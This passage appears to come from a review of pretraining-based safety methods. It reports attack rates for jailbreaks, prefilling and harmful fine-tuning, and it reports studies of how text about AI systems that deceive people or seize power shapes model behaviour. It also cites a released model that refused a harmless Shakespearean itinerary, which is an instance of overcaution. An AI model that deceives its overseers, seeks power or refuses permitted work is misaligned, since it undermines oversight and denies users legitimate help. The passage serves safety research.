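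| Pretraining text | Prefilling | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful statements removed | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| Harmful statements rewritten as warnings | 43.0 | 62.0 |
| Harmful statements removed, safety reflections added | 7.6 | 2.2 |

The first model combined training data on which drugs cause heart failure with a skill it had learned from safe examples, working back from an effect to a drug. Rewriting worked less well than removal, presumably because the warnings still named the drug. Rewriting is a poor substitute for filtering when the facts themselves are dangerous, because a rewrite that keeps those facts still allows them to be misused.

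Removing every mention of an unsafe outcome brought both attack rates close to zero but cut accuracy on acceptable questions from 73% to 54%. Part of this loss is due to the test's design, since some acceptable questions are about dangerous side effects, which were absent from this model's training data.

The last row of the table uses the paper's own method, Safety Reflection Pretraining. A program splits each document into segments of up to about 100 words, and a small classifier judges each one. After each segment, the program inserts a short verdict, either "safe" or "unsafe" with a category such as violence. An end-of-text marker follows each "unsafe" verdict, so the model learns to stop there. Unlike the tags in Safety Pretraining, which occur at random places and only in unsafe text, these verdicts come at regular intervals in all text and always judge what came just before, so the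 method works with ordinary decoding.

The researchers also tested the method on real text, with 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests, depending on which stages of training included reflections. The GCG columns use two different sets of requests.

| Stages with reflections | GCG, set 1 | GCG, set 2 | Prefilling |
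|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 21.2 | 35.7 | 64.2 |
| Pretraining only | 22.4 | 60.2 | 65.5 |
| Post-training only | 4.9 | 7.4 | 17.7 |
| Both | 2.9 | 1.6 | 7.5 |

Most of the protection came from post-training. Reflections in pretraining reduced the remaining failures by about 40–80%, but they did not help or even did harm when ordinary post-training followed. The benefit of pretraining on them persisted up to four billion parameters, the largest size tested. However, models that learned reflections only in post-training became much better at recognising unsafe text as they grew, so the benefit may be smaller in very large models. General benchmark scores fell by less than a point.

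The paper also compares its model with the one that Maini and colleagues released. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the released model complied with more than 75% of harmful requests (more than 60% with SafeBeam), while the model with reflections complied with 7%. The released model also refused some harmless requests. It declined to write a Shakespearean itinerary for a trip to Japan, partly because it said this would be culturally inappropriate. Maini and colleagues had found no such problem in their test of harmless requests on sensitive subjects. The two models had different post-training and different amounts of pretraining data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reflections.

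The 7% rate also depends on the developer controlling both fine-tuning and inference. The developer mixed a few of the model's original training examples into the attacker's data and began every answer with the token that opens a reflection. Without these measures, the model complied with 79.5% of requests after harmful fine-tuning and 20.8% after harmless fine-tuning. Reflections therefore offer little protection once a developer publishes the weights.

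### Text about AI systems and the alignment prior

Developers can also add text about how AI systems behave. When a base model continues a document as an AI assistant, it draws on the text about AI systems in its corpus, much of which describes machines that deceive people or seize power. The model may then behave the same way, which Tice and colleagues call self-fulfilling misalignment.

In symbols, their alignment prior is the probability that a base model gives to an action a once a prompt has set a character c and a situation s:

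alignment prior = Q(a | c, s)

One base model can therefore have a different prior for each character. In the main experiments, the character was an AI system and the model chose between two actions.

Tice and colleagues pretrained their models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. For one model, they used a blocklist to remove most text about AI, which was about 9% of the documents. For others, they added synthetic news articles, research papers, stories and other documents, which made up about 1% of the tokens. Each synthetic document describes an AI system in a situation like one of the test questions, the action it takes and its reasons for rejecting the alternative.

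The "matched" questions in the table are those for which the researchers generated documents, about 2,800 per question for each type of conduct. They generated none for the held-out questions, which came from a textbook. The first three columns of figures give the percentage of misaligned choices. Post-training consisted of supervised fine-tuning and preference training, after which the researchers tested the models with a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless.

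| Text about AI | Base, matched | Base, held-out | Post-trained, matched | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 | 34 | 49 |
| Mostly removed | 31 | 22 | 28 | 48 |
| Ordinary, plus bad conduct | 51 | 40 | 21 | 46 |
| Ordinary, plus good conduct | 9 | 6 | 9 | 45 |
| Mostly removed, plus good conduct | 4 | 4 | 7 | 47 |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and the effect carried over to the held-out questions. Documents about bad conduct made the base model slightly worse on matched questions, but after post-training that model did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues note that this resembles the 4chan result. The advantage disappeared when the bad examples were added only during midtraining or just after it. Those models still chose the misaligned action 42–43% of the time after post-training.

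Adding the good examples lowered the benchmark average by up to four points. Much of the loss came from two tests. On one of them, a test of physical common sense, the score fell from 66% to 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Some of the loss may be chance, because there was only one training run for each mixture.

The effect may also be narrow. The synthetic documents closely resemble the test questions, and stories about kind and loyal AI characters worked far less well. Adding good examples barely changed the models' scores on general personality traits and did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of harmful data misbehaves more widely.

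### Can a model avoid wrongs it has never read about?

Removing text about AI misconduct might leave a model unable to tell which actions are wrong. An AI system that has never read about deceiving its overseers might not recognise that a convenient omission in a report is a form of deception. A personality test gives this worry some support, because the base model trained on filtered text showed more manipulative and callous traits than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues think the filtered model had learned little about how an AI system should behave, which pushed its answers closer to random guesses.

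They largely accept the objection as a criticism of filtering alone. They reply that good examples can supply the missing understanding, since many of their documents show an AI system considering a misaligned action and deciding against it. The last row of the table supports this, because the model with both filtering and good examples had the lowest misalignment rates. They still see a use for filtering material that would help a model misbehave, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor its reasoning. For the rest, they suggest adding good examples and putting existing discussions of misalignment in context.

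### Later documents and reinforcement learning

A developer doesn't need to repeat pretraining to get most of this effect. Tice and colleagues trained the finished ordinary base model on one billion more tokens, half of them from the good-conduct documents. Its misalignment rate on matched questions fell to 1%. After post-training, the rate was 9%, the same as for the model trained on ten times as many of these documents throughout pretraining.

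In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) found a comparable effect in later training of older Claude models. Documents about the principles that Anthropic wants Claude to follow, stories about well-behaved AI systems, and practice in advising people on ethical dilemmas all improved behaviour in situations very different from the training data. Training on examples close to a particular test raised the score on that test but did not improve results in separate audits. This makes the close match between documents and questions in the experiments by Tice and colleagues more concerning. Stories helped in the Claude experiments, which also suggests that their failure in the smaller models may not be general.

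Good post-training can sometimes achieve as much without special pretraining. Tice and colleagues tested OLMo 2, an open model of similar size trained without their documents, and it chose the misaligned action 8% of the time under the same prompt. Their own post-training data mostly covered toxic or dangerous requests rather than deception or power-seeking by AI systems, so their baseline may have been unusually easy to improve on.

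None of the four pretraining studies put its models through reinforcement learning, which is now a large part of post-training at the leading developers. The formula for the reward-tilted distribution gives a rough idea of what might happen. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty multiplies the odds of the misaligned action by exp(Δ/β), where Δ is its advantage in reward over the aligned one. Good-conduct documents reduced those odds in the base model by a factor of about eight. An extra reward of 2.1β for the misaligned action would cancel that reduction, and with long training and a weak penalty, even a small flaw in the reward could be enough. If the two actions earned the same reward, the reduction would remain.
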